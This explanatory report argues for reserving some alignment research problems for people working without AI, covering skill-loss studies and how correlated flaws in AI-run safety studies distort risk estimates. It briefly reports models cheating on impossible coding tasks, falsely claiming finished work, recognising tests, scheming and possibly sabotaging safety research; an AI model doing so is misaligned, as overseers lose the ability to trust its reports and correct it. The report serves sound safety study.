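# Reserving alignment research problems for unaided human work

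## What it means to reserve a research problem, and who has suggested it

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. For example, a project might train a small model to lie in known circumstances and then test ways of catching it, or try to explain a network's answer from its weights and internal activity. People used to do nearly all of this work themselves. AI agents (language models that write and run code, often for hours at a stretch) now do a growing part of it. Alignment research that these agents propose, run or write up is called automated alignment research. Reserving a research problem means setting it aside for people to work on unaided, with no AI system generating ideas, code, analysis or text.

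The case for automating alignment research is mostly about time. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that learning to build superintelligence safely may take a huge amount of difficult work, and that this work may have to happen fast because AI labour will also be speeding up capabilities research. Human researchers are slow and scarce. He thinks using AI systems that do alignment research as well as top human experts is probably quicker and more likely to succeed than what he calls the humans-only path, though he also describes many ways automation could fail.

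In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute (2026) describe how a programme of automated alignment research might run. Copies of the current agent work with human researchers on alignment techniques for the next, more capable agent. Together they produce a safety assessment, an overall judgement, based on many studies, of how likely the next agent is to be safe. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys that agent, which then helps assess its own successor. At first, people set the research directions and put the assessments together. Later, agents do much of this too, and the remaining people act roughly like a funding body evaluating the work it has funded.

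### How much of the research AI already does

Most of what outsiders know about how much AI research is done by AI comes from the laboratories' own counts. In September 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. *AI is now building AI* (Raj, 2026) explains the scale behind this figure, which the research organisation Epoch AI developed. It runs from AL0, where AI has no involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development was at AL3 or above, meaning that AI did at least large chunks of the work under close direction. A reserved problem would be AL0 work, and by Anthropic's count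 all work below AL3 has already shrunk to less than a tenth of its AI research and development.

Two other self-reported figures support the same conclusion. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reported that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May. OpenAI counted 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday in its research organisation in mid-August.

None of these numbers is about alignment research in particular. The closest is a breakdown of computing power, which Raj also reports. In a sample week in July, safety work used about 6 per cent of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development, but about 12 per cent of the part that AI drove. This suggests that safety work is, if anything, more automated than the rest, but the evidence is weak because, as Anthropic cautions, much safety research takes a lot of time and little computing power.

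In April 2026 Anthropic published the results of giving Claude-based agents an open alignment question, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap they closed between the performance of the weak supervisor alone and that of the strong model after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, for roughly $18,000 of computing. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, but the agents designed every experiment themselves. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

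### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

That project suited agents partly because it came with a score. Much of alignment research does not, and researchers usually describe the difference as a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy tasks, which Bowkis and colleagues take from the alignment researcher Jan Leike. People can clearly check whether a crisp task has succeeded, so experts reliably agree on the right answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and competent judges may disagree about whether it was done well.

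One study can contain both crisp and fuzzy tasks. Writing code to run an existing honesty test on a new model is crisp, because the code either runs the test correctly or doesn't. Deciding what the model's score implies about its honesty in real use is fuzzy. Someone has to judge whether the test covered the right situations, whether the model behaved differently because it recognised a test, and how far the result applies outside the laboratory.

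Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. Most people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though few could write down the rule they use. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically flawed. They think alignment has an unusual number of these, because researchers cannot observe the thing they care about. Researchers can make a model more capable by training it, scoring it on a benchmark, adjusting and repeating, but they cannot safely release a powerful model to find out whether it would do serious harm. Instead, they study stand-ins such as honesty tests and weaker models, and then argue from the stand-in to the real case. Tasks that look crisp also involve fuzzy decisions. An agent that searches for bad behaviour automatically still has to pick which behaviours to look for, build a setting that might bring them out, and decide what to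 report.

Carlsmith instead divides research into three kinds: work where the only question is whether a number went up, "normal science" (experiments, hypotheses, mathematics), and conceptual research, where people must rely on thinking it through without experiments or formal proof. He puts a lot of alignment research in normal science, and he is fairly optimistic about automating that part because people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Most of his apparent disagreement with Bowkis and colleagues is resolved by separating experiments from the inferences drawn from them, since running a good experiment on a model is normal science but inferring from it that the model is safe usually isn't.

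Anyone can mark an unaided answer right or wrong if the reserved question is crisp, but if the question is fuzzy, the answer is one more judgement to weigh against the others.

### What a reserved problem is

A reserved problem is a research question that an organization assigns to people working without AI help, either for a stated time or until they solve it. For example, a research group might reserve the question of whether a lie detector that reads a model's internal activity, and worked on one set of test questions, also works on another. It might give two researchers six weeks to write the code, run the experiment, interpret the results and write them up themselves. Their colleagues would keep using AI agents for all other work.

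An AI-free day is different because it reserves time rather than a problem. The two researchers might work on the detector by hand on Friday and pass it to Claude on Monday. That might be good for their skills, but an unknown amount of the finished result would still come from Claude.

Reserving a stage of the work is much more common. People choose the questions and judge the answers, and agents do most of the work in between. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, while people still set the priorities. *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (Africa, 2026) recommends a division of this kind for alignment and sorts the work into four categories. At one end is specified execution, such as running a benchmark suite on a new model, which Africa expected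 in March 2026 to be almost fully automated within 6 to 12 months. Next is open-ended technical work, such as designing a new test for a specific capability. Then comes formalisation, such as defining "deceptive alignment" precisely enough that a researcher could write and trust a test for it. At the other end is strategic judgement about which research directions deserve effort. Africa wants his own team to concentrate on formalisation and strategy and build tools to offload the execution.

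Africa's reason is that AI cannot yet do formalisation and strategy well, and he doubts that it will within 18 months. That reason will stop applying if models improve enough. A reserved problem is left entirely to people, including the parts that an agent could do quickly and well. A problem can be reserved even if an agent would be no worse at it than people, and the clearest cases are problems that AI could probably solve.

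Barring AI from a whole field would go much further than either. If the field were lie detectors, for example, nobody studying them could use an agent for any part of the work. A reserve covers only individual questions, and anyone may still automate neighbouring ones, however similar.

### Who has suggested what

Nobody seems to have proposed reserved alignment problems in quite this form, though several people have proposed or practised parts of the idea.

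The simplest version is a private habit. In August 2025, Anthropic interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers for *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025), and some of them deliberately practised without AI. One engineer said they occasionally did not ask Claude for help, even with a problem they knew it could "nail", because this kept them sharp. This is the nearest thing to a reserve that anyone has described, because the engineer sets aside particular problems rather than particular days, and chooses ones that AI can already solve. But it is very informal, since nobody assigns the problem or decides how long to reserve it. It also comes from software engineering, and its only aim is to maintain the engineer's own skill.

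Heidari and Mohseni (2026), two researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, make a much fuller argument in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, a paper about science in general. They assume that AI is more accurate, less biased and more efficient than human researchers, so that their argument will still hold as models improve. They argue that one indispensable aim of science is understanding that a human community shares and passes on. In their sense, people understand a claim when they can explain it and its limits, challenge it and if necessary reject it, and keep using their own skills without depending wholly on a particular AI system.

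From this they derive a two-part test for handing a research task to AI:

- Human understanding: researchers may delegate the task only if their community, without leaning on the AI, can still make sense of the results, argue for them and dispute them, and will not lose the skills that this takes.
- Human direction: judgements about which questions matter and what findings mean stay with people who answer for them. Funders, institutions and affected communities answer for the goals and uses of research, and researchers answer for the scientific process.

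They require understanding because it is worth having for its own sake and because it lets a community notice and correct failures, including failures of the systems it relies on. They base the requirement of direction on self-determination, arguing that people cannot contest or correct what they do not understand, so a society that has control without understanding is not really governing itself.

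The point about correcting failures matters most for alignment. An AI system that is more accurate than people today may not stay accurate in new domains, and may not pursue human ends. Heidari and Mohseni argue that confirming that it does either requires a check that does not rely entirely on the systems being examined. Most sciences use AI systems to study something else, such as a protein, but automated alignment research uses them to study AI systems, often ones closely related to those doing the research. Heidari and Mohseni do not develop this case, but they concede that the argument from correcting failures would carry less weight if someone solved alignment and could verify the solution.

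Heidari and Mohseni also answer the objection that science loses skills all the time. Few researchers now compute by hand what their statistical software computes, and hardly anyone minds. They reply that when individuals gave up a task in the past, the understanding usually moved to other people, such as specialists, toolmakers and teachers. Earlier tools also automated single steps and left people to judge the results, whereas AI can take over the checking as well. This seems right, but the test applies to the community and not to each researcher, so a fairly small number of people who kept the skill might be enough to pass it. If so, the test supports a small reserve much better than a large one, though Heidari and Mohseni don't draw that inference.

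Their practical advice restricts AI use by career stage and doesn't reserve particular problems. They recommend that early-career researchers choose and carry out their methods, interpret their results and fix their own errors without AI until senior colleagues judge them competent. They would let AI do independent replication (testing a published result again), though they think replicating work by hand is still valuable training. They call these recommendations defaults, "not categorical restrictions", and reject blanket bans because those would give up legitimate uses and lead people to hide the rest. Since nobody can observe what a researcher does in private, they would mostly test whether people can answer for their work without AI. They come closest to picking out problems when they discuss findings that AI has verified and nobody yet understands. They would have people work first on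 understanding the findings whose failure would be harmful or hard to reverse, and those that many other findings depend on. Much alignment research would qualify, but they would still allow AI to help people understand it.

Mathematicians have gone furthest towards a collective position. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), published on 2 June. A working group of 16 drafted it over eight months, following a conference at Leiden University in September 2025. Alper and colleagues worry that research questions will gain priority because machines can handle them, regardless of how significant experts think they are, and that mathematicians may permanently lose a broader understanding of their field.

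The declaration responds to that worry by setting norms, and it reserves no problems for people. It says mathematicians should disclose the tools they use, take sole responsibility for the correctness of what they publish, and keep credit and authorship with people. It also suggests that professional bodies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in automated proofs. It comes closest to reserving problems when it asks individuals to consider which automated tools to use, "or whether to use them at all", and suggests that preserving the values of mathematics may be worth a delay in getting results. Each mathematician makes that decision, as each engineer does under the habit at Anthropic.

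Within alignment research, most proposals are about how to automate well. Bowkis and colleagues are very worried about undetected mistakes in automated work, but they argue for training agents to perform reliably on the fuzzy tasks that people find hard to supervise. As of October 2026, no AI laboratory or research institute appears to have published a list of alignment problems that it keeps for unaided human work, though one could be reserving problems internally.

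Any argument for a list of reserved problems therefore has to draw on work written for other purposes, and it rests on two claims. The skill rationale is that reserved problems keep researchers able to do alignment research and to judge it, including research done by AI. The evidence rationale is that unaided results are useful because their errors are less correlated with those of AI systems, which may share training data and so tend to be wrong in the same cases.

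## Keeping human research skill through unaided practice

The argument for keeping research skill through unaided practice depends on four claims. Researchers who hand work to AI agents get less practice at it. With less practice, their skills weaken or never form. Researchers with weaker skills are worse at judging what the agents produce. And solving some problems unaided gives researchers enough practice to build and keep their skills.

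Experiments show fairly clearly that people tend to learn less from a new task when AI helps them do it. It is much less clear that experts who use AI lose skills they already have, and there is hardly any direct evidence on whether working on a few problems without AI would help.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

*AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026), a paper about medical training, distinguishes between losing a skill through disuse (deskilling), failing to acquire a skill that should have formed (never-skilling), and acquiring a flawed skill that looks like real learning (mis-skilling).

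All of these could happen in alignment research. Someone who built lie detectors by hand for five years and then left the work to agents for two may have lost some of the skill. Someone who joined the field this year and has always had agents may never have developed it. A newcomer who learned from an agent's fluent but wrong explanation of why a detector failed would hold a false belief and have little reason to doubt it.

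A reserve may only need to give experienced researchers occasional practice, but it would have to give newcomers something closer to a course. A senior engineer in Anthropic's 2025 staff study said they had developed their judgement by doing software engineering "the hard way", and that someone earlier in their career would need a lot of deliberate effort to keep improving. Heidari and Mohseni's test is whether a research community would lose the skills it needs to dispute AI results. A community could fail that test without any individual losing a skill, if its experts retired and the newcomers never caught up.

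Never-skilling is also harder to notice. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that the usual data on AI adoption show people using skills they already have, but very little about whether they are forming new ones. A laboratory's output could rise for years while its newest researchers learned little. But the paper does not claim that current evidence proves AI is eroding learning at scale.

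### What people stop practising

The first claim in the chain is almost true by definition, since someone who delegates a task doesn't do it. It is harder to say which skills go unpractised. The 132 engineers and researchers whom Anthropic surveyed in August 2025 said they used Claude in 59 per cent of their work, up from 28 per cent a year earlier. Fifty-five per cent used it every day to fix errors in code and 42 per cent to understand existing code, both skills that someone would need to check an agent's work.

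Some of the lost practice is incidental to the task. One engineer explained that people who debug a hard problem by hand read a lot of documentation and code that doesn't help them solve it, but that teaches them how the whole system works. Much less of that happens when Claude goes straight to the problem. The loss may extend to reading other people's work. In *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), programmers reported reviewing colleagues' code less when they worked with AI.

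Delegation also brings new kinds of practice. Engineers at Anthropic who specialised in databases and servers were building user interfaces, and one estimated that at least 70 per cent of their work had shifted to reviewing and revising code. This suggests an objection to the rationale for unaided practice. If people need to be good at reviewing AI work, then doing it all day should be excellent practice, and solving problems by hand might waste time.

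### A trial of learning with and without AI

The best evidence on that objection is a randomised trial in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026). Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete two short tasks using Trio, a Python library new to all of them. Trio is for writing asynchronous code, which keeps several operations going at once. One task was to write a timer that printed every second while other functions ran.

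Half the participants could use an AI assistant, which could write a complete, correct solution on request. The other half worked without it. All participants had web search, written instructions and up to 35 minutes, and were told to work as fast as possible. They then took a 14-question quiz, without AI, on the concepts they had just used.

The AI group averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the unaided group 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary of the trial. The averages were about three quarters of a standard deviation apart (effect size 0.738), and a gap this large would be unlikely by chance (p = 0.010). The exact size of the gap is slightly uncertain because Shen and Tamkin give it both as 17 per cent and as 4.15 points on a 27-point quiz, which is about 15 per cent. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but this difference could easily have been chance.

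The gap was largest on debugging questions and smallest on questions about reading code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because both groups read plenty of code, while the unaided group ran into more errors and had to fix them. The median participant hit three errors without AI and one with it. Some of those errors came from misunderstanding the Trio library, so fixing them meant learning how it worked. This is some evidence that reviewing AI output is not enough practice, since people who mostly read correct code may learn to follow code without learning to debug it. But Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question, and with so few participants the pattern could be noise.

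They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

| How participants used AI | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had AI write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only conceptual questions and fixed errors themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
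| Had AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Started with questions, then had AI write everything | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had AI repeatedly debug or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The people who used AI to understand the task scored about as well as those who had no AI. If that pattern is real, using AI as a tutor might protect skills while giving up less of AI's help than a ban would. But the groups are tiny, and nobody assigned people to them. Someone who stops to ask how a library works might have learned it anyway.

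*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, has the same problem. Participants solved some puzzles alone, then could request AI help, then solved more alone. Those who had asked for help did worse once it was gone, but they had chosen to ask, so the help may not explain the difference. The study also varied the cost of help, and people asked more often when it was lower. This is a reason to set unaided problems in advance, because someone with an agent readily available may find it hard to decide each time to work without it.

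Shen and Tamkin's trial is about never-skilling, since everyone was learning something new and nobody's existing skills had time to decay. Over half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although Anthropic's summary describes them as mostly junior. The unaided group scored higher on average at every level of experience, so general experience doesn't seem to protect people from learning less about a new tool when they work with AI help. This is relevant to alignment research, where methods change so quickly that even senior people are often beginners.

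The trial lasted about an hour and the quiz came straight after the tasks, so the results can't show whether the gap would last a month or whether the AI group would catch up once they had to use Trio in a real job. The AI group used GPT-4o, now an old model, in a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect that agents, which do more of the work themselves, would cause a larger loss. That seems likely, but they did not test it.

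### Whether experts lose skills they already have

The most cited study of skill loss among experts is *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). It followed 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI tool that marks possible polyps on the screen during the examination. The tool switched on or off depending on the date, so the doctors kept doing some examinations without it.

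The researchers compared unaided examinations in the three months before the tool arrived with unaided examinations in the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) in 28.4 per cent of patients (226 of 795) before the tool arrived and in 22.4 per cent (145 of 648) afterwards. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

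The study had no comparison group of doctors who never received the tool, so what looks like rapid deskilling could be the result of anything else that changed over that winter. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. If the new patients were less likely to have adenomas, the detection rate would have fallen even if the doctors were as skilled as before. Busier doctors might also have spent less time looking, but the researchers had no data on how long each inspection took.

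The drop remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they didn't know why 37 per cent of the patients had come for an examination. They also note that detection rates fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, as tends to happen after an unusually good period. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors other than AI might have influenced the result.

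The detection rate with the tool switched on also makes a change in patients more plausible. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of those patients, also below the original 28.4 per cent, though this difference was not statistically significant. A drop in skill could explain that too, if it outweighed the help from the tool, but a simpler explanation is that there were fewer adenomas to find.

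Even if the tool did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost any skill. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to AI support become less motivated and less focused without it. A doctor who pays less attention without AI might recover as soon as someone points this out, while one who has forgotten what a flat adenoma looks like needs retraining.

A later trial found no such drop. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. (Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study.) Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent afterwards. Among the seven less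 experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent afterwards. That final rate was not significantly different from the starting rate after adjusting for differences between doctors.

The Norwegian trial also had no comparison group, and three of the less experienced doctors did only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase. It could have missed a modest loss of skill. It could also have missed a failure to learn, since doctors early in their careers might have improved over that period if they had never had AI. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a review of AI in cancer detection, calls the research on deskilling in colonoscopy inconsistent, and that seems right.

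Together, the two studies fit poorly with the skill rationale. The Polish doctors did nearly half of their examinations without AI after the tool arrived, about 34 each in three months, yet their unaided detection rate fell. The Norwegian doctors used AI throughout the inspection in the middle phase, for an average of 134 examinations each, and their unaided performance held up. If lack of practice were the main cause of decline, we would expect the opposite results. The comparison is loose because the studies used different tools and counted different things, but neither gives much support to the claim that regular unaided work is what maintains experts' skill.

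Skill loss may take longer than a few months to appear. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes research that Tapani Rinta-Kahila published in 2018 on accountants who had relied on a non-AI automated accounting system for more than a decade. When they no longer had it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Alignment researchers have had capable agents for much less time than that, so a laboratory that finds no deskilling among its senior staff today has learned little about how skilled they will be in 2030.

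### Whether weaker skill means worse judgement

Anthropic's staff study describes a "paradox of supervision", in which using Claude well requires supervising it, and supervising it requires the coding skills that people may lose by using it too much. One person said they worried much more about this than about their own skills, because weaker skills would mostly harm their ability to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled Claude proposing a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like something a very talented junior engineer might suggest, and said it took experience to see the danger.

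These are the opinions of volunteers who work for the company that makes Claude and did not answer anonymously. The Trio trial adds some evidence, because reviewers use debugging skills. But Shen and Tamkin never asked anyone to review an AI system's work, so it is an inference that people with lower quiz scores would miss more of its errors.

Tsim and colleagues cite more relevant research, in which people who relied more on AI caught fewer of its errors but were no less confident. They also cite an experiment in which medical students who saw misleading AI explanations made less accurate diagnoses than students who saw no explanation. Both findings concern people who were relying on AI at the time. They might have caught the errors if they had been paying attention, so neither finding shows that lost skill was the cause.

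Some of Anthropic's staff thought losing skills was not a serious problem. One said they were certainly losing their software engineering skills, but the skills could come back if needed. Another had lost only less important abilities, such as making charts, and could still write critical code very well. A third objected that worrying about getting rusty assumes coding will one day go back to how it was before AI. Some compared the change to the arrival of higher-level programming languages, after which most programmers no longer had to manage a computer's memory by hand. One engineer who made this comparison added that most people had also lost a deep understanding of how memory works.

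The argument that skills can come back is a good one for much software engineering. If an application crashes, the engineers find out and can relearn what they need to fix it. The argument is weaker for alignment research, because a wrong conclusion about a model's honesty may not cause any visible failure until much later. People can relearn a skill only once they realise they need it, and the research Tsim and colleagues cite suggests that confidence may not fall along with the ability to catch errors. The argument also doesn't apply to newcomers, who have no earlier skill to recover.

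The argument that some skills don't matter is partly right. A professor who has not written code for ten years may still be very good at spotting a missing control experiment. Reviewing research does not require every skill needed to do it, and a reserve that kept people quick at routine coding might not improve their judgement at all. Still, it is hard to know which skills are safe to lose. Researchers often discover that an experiment is broken when they plot the data, for example, even though making charts sounds unimportant.

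### The missing test

None of these studies tests a reserve. To support one fully, researchers would have to show that people who use AI for most of their work but solve a few problems without it are better at judging AI work than people who use AI for everything.

The unaided group in Shen and Tamkin's trial is a partial substitute, because those 26 people did roughly what a researcher does on a reserved problem and learned more than the aided group. But the quiz covered the same concepts they had just practised. The case for a reserve depends on the benefit spreading to other work, so that six weeks of unaided work on lie detectors also makes someone better at reviewing an agent's study of, say, whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Some of the benefit probably does spread, because people use many of the same habits to check any experiment, but the trial didn't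 measure how much.

It also doesn't show how often people would need to practise. If the Polish result is real, 34 unaided examinations in three months did not prevent a decline, which would be discouraging for a laboratory planning one unaided problem a year. If the Norwegian result is the better guide, experts may need no special practice, at least for the first several months. Mori told Scientific American that there is currently "no established solution against deskilling".

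In an informal trial, it would be easy to mistake a selection effect for an improvement in skill. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) compares the practice records of 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, with their performance in elite contests that prohibit AI. Its results are consistent with those contests selecting people who had used AI to add to their practice and excluding people who had let it replace their practice. They don't show that entering a contest without AI makes anyone better. Similarly, if a laboratory noticed that the people who took on reserved problems were its best reviewers, the reason might only be that its best people like working on them.

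A proper test would assign people at random. For example, an employer could take engineers who normally use agents and have them solve a problem unaided every month, every quarter, or never, depending on their group. After a year, everyone would review a set of AI-written studies containing known errors, and the employer would count how many errors each group caught. This would need far more people than most alignment teams have, so it would probably have to start with software engineers or students.

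Without a test like this, reserving problems to protect human skill is a reasonable bet for newcomers, since there is at least a randomised trial of learning in that group. For experienced researchers, it is more of a precaution.

### What makes a good practice problem

If a laboratory does reserve problems to maintain skills, the evidence gives some guidance about which ones to choose.

People need to find out when they are wrong. The programmers who worked without AI got an error message whenever their code failed, and dealing with those messages seems to have taught them a lot. A doctor who overlooks an adenoma usually doesn't find out. This might be why unaided examinations did so little to preserve the Polish doctors' skill, though that is speculation.

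Researchers get quick feedback on well-defined alignment problems, but judgement matters most on fuzzy ones, where feedback is slow or never comes. They can get feedback by practising on problems whose answers somebody else already knows. For example, a colleague could train a small model to behave badly in a particular situation and ask the researcher to find out when and why it does so. Repeating a published experiment can work similarly. Experienced colleagues can also give feedback on reasoning that can't be tested, but a laboratory may need to arrange this deliberately, since one senior engineer at Anthropic said that junior staff now came to them with questions less often.

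The problems also need to start easy and get harder. One engineer worried that using Claude lets people skip learning a task on an easy version, and that they then struggle with a harder one. Agents make this worse by taking over the easiest work first, which leaves people the hardest problems and gives newcomers no way to work up to them. So a reserve for newcomers should include problems that an agent could finish in minutes, even though this looks wasteful.

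A problem should be difficult because of the skill it is meant to teach. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, only 60 per cent of the unaided group finished in time, and several got stuck on details of Python that had nothing to do with Trio. They added hints about those details before the main trial. A reserve could, for example, provide working code for loading a model so that researchers can spend their time on the experiment.

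Finally, the problem should use the skills needed to review AI research. Shen and Tamkin's quiz tested debugging, code reading and understanding of concepts. They left out code writing so that small syntax errors, which an AI query or a web search can easily correct, would affect the scores less. They also found no notable difference in scores between people who pasted the AI's code and people who typed it out by hand, which suggests that typing it out teaches very little.

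For alignment, the equivalent skills include noticing when a result looks too good, thinking of other explanations for it, designing an experiment that could rule them out, and deciding how much the result shows about a model in real use. Finding out why a lie detector works on one set of questions and fails on another uses all of these skills, while writing a standard training script from memory uses almost none. Two researchers could also exchange their finished work and look for each other's mistakes without AI, which would give them practice at reviewing and feedback on what they had missed.

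## Keeping a line of evidence that does not depend on AI

Reserving problems could be worthwhile even if it did nothing for anyone's skills. Suppose a laboratory has dozens of AI-run studies that all suggest its next model is safe. It might still want one study that people did without AI, in case the others are all wrong for the same reason. That study's value depends on how likely such a shared mistake is and whether people working unaided would make it too.

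### How sound studies can add up to a wrong answer

Bowkis and colleagues describe in detail how shared mistakes could mislead a developer. A safety assessment will probably have to combine many studies, because it is hard to think of one experiment that would settle the question. An honesty test covers only the situations it includes, and a lie detector that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Each study supports the conclusion a little, and somebody has to judge how strongly they support it together.

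Combining evidence from several studies would be easy if their errors were independent. Bowkis and colleagues imagine that the current agent has written ten papers, each with evidence that the next agent is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden goal). Ten independent papers would make scheming look very unlikely. But all ten might rely on the same theory of why AI agents behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all the papers may be wrong, and the risk is much higher than it looked. Even if each paper's stated uncertainty is honest, someone who combines the papers as if they were independent can make this mistake.

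Bowkis and colleagues trace these correlations to the agents, the human reviewers and the research process. Copies of an agent have the same weights, and agents trained with the same reward model (a system that scores their answers) inherit its biases. Reviewers also share biases, and studies often share assumptions, methods and concepts, whoever carries them out.

Unaided work removes only the errors that come from the agents. The people doing it may well have the same biases as the reviewers, and they will inherit the field's assumptions and methods unless they choose different ones.

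Some correlations are easy to notice, such as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others may stay hidden until something changes. For example, several papers might assume that a model can't deliberately interfere with its own training, and all of them would become unreliable at once if a later agent learned how to. A developer could make the evidence easier to combine by having an agent pick a few key papers, but the developer would then have to trust the agent's choice.

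### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Shared errors would matter less if reviewers caught them. Bowkis and colleagues give several reasons to expect reviewers to miss more errors in research done by AI than in research done by people. Agents learn partly from human approval, so the errors that survive training tend to be ones that people don't notice. Agents also make mistakes that a human researcher would be unlikely to make, so a reviewer might not think to check for them. For example, an agent might save a test for scheming in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test to the model. Agents also produce a lot of research quickly, which leaves less time to review each study. Later on, they may rely on arguments that nobody can follow.

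These reasons don't all support unaided work equally. If an agent's mistakes are strange, people who do the study themselves will probably avoid them without trying, including mistakes they would have missed as reviewers. But if the surviving errors are ones people systematically overlook, people might also overlook them in their own work.

This concern also rests more on argument than on measurement. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45 per cent of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29 per cent of samples. These results show that models often produce misleading work, but not that the problems are hard to detect, and Bowkis and colleagues say that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch. The blog post *Preparing for Automated Alignment* describes a more direct test, in which safety researchers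 would review flawed AI outputs without knowing about the flaws. The author hasn't run it and now thinks the design mostly doesn't work.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest training agents better, testing them on finished projects whose results are already known, and having them condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people could check. They do not propose reserving problems for people, and using their paper to argue for a reserve requires claims about human researchers that they don't make. Unaided work might also give some protection against AI agents that deliberately sabotage safety research, a danger that Bowkis and colleagues mention but set aside.

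### What one unaided study could add

An example with invented numbers shows why a shared flaw matters. Suppose a new model has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe before anyone studies it. It then passes ten AI-run studies, each of which would pass a safe model 95 per cent of the time and an unsafe one 20 per cent of the time.

A safe model is 4.75 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass any one study (95 divided by 20). If the studies are independent, these ratios multiply, so ten passes favour safety by 4.75 to the power of 10, or about 5.8 million to 1. The odds of safety were 4 to 1 before the studies, so after ten passes the chance that the model is unsafe is about 1 in 23 million.

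Now add a 10 per cent chance that the studies share a flaw that makes every one of them pass an unsafe model as readily as a safe one. For example, they might all use questions that the model recognises as a test. An unsafe model could pass all ten studies by luck, which is extremely unlikely, or because of the flaw, which isn't. The ratio becomes:

$$\frac{0.95^{10}}{0.9 \times 0.20^{10} + 0.1 \times 0.95^{10}} \approx 10$$

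So the ten studies raise the odds of safety from 4 to 1 to only 40 to 1, which leaves a chance of about 2.4 per cent that the model is unsafe. Most of the studies added little, because the ratio is already 9.2 after three passes and no number of further AI studies with the same possible flaw can push it above 10. In general, the limit is 1 divided by the chance of the flaw.

Suppose two researchers now do a weaker study unaided, one that would pass an unsafe model 40 per cent of the time.

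| Evidence | Chance that the model is unsafe |
|---|---|
| Before any studies | 20% |
| Ten AI passes, all independent | 1 in 23 million |
| Ten AI passes, with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 2.4% |
| The same, plus an eleventh AI pass | 2.4% |
| The same ten, plus an unaided pass that can't have the flaw | 1.0% |
| The same ten, plus an unaided pass with an even chance of sharing any flaw | 1.7% |
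| The same ten, plus an unaided fail that can't have the flaw | 23% |

The unaided study more than halves the remaining risk, even though each AI study is better at catching unsafe models. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) makes the same point about forecasting, where a weaker forecaster whose errors are uncorrelated with the group's can add more than a stronger one who repeats what the group already knows.

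The bottom row probably matters most in practice. If the model fails the unaided study, the chance that it is unsafe rises from 2.4 to 23 per cent, which should make a laboratory pause and investigate. Failing an eleventh AI study would barely change that chance from 2.4 per cent, because after ten passes the model is almost certainly either safe or benefiting from the flaw, and in both cases it would fail the next AI study 5 per cent of the time. About three quarters of the models that failed an unaided study at this point would still be safe, so the laboratory would need to be willing to spend time finding out whether the failure was a false alarm.

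The result depends heavily on the chance of a shared flaw, which nobody knows how to measure. If that chance is 1 per cent, ten AI passes would bring the risk down to about 0.25 per cent, and an unaided pass could remove only a little more. The result also depends on whether people would have the same flaw. The figure of 1.0 per cent assumes they can't, which is almost certainly too generous.

### Programs that people wrote separately

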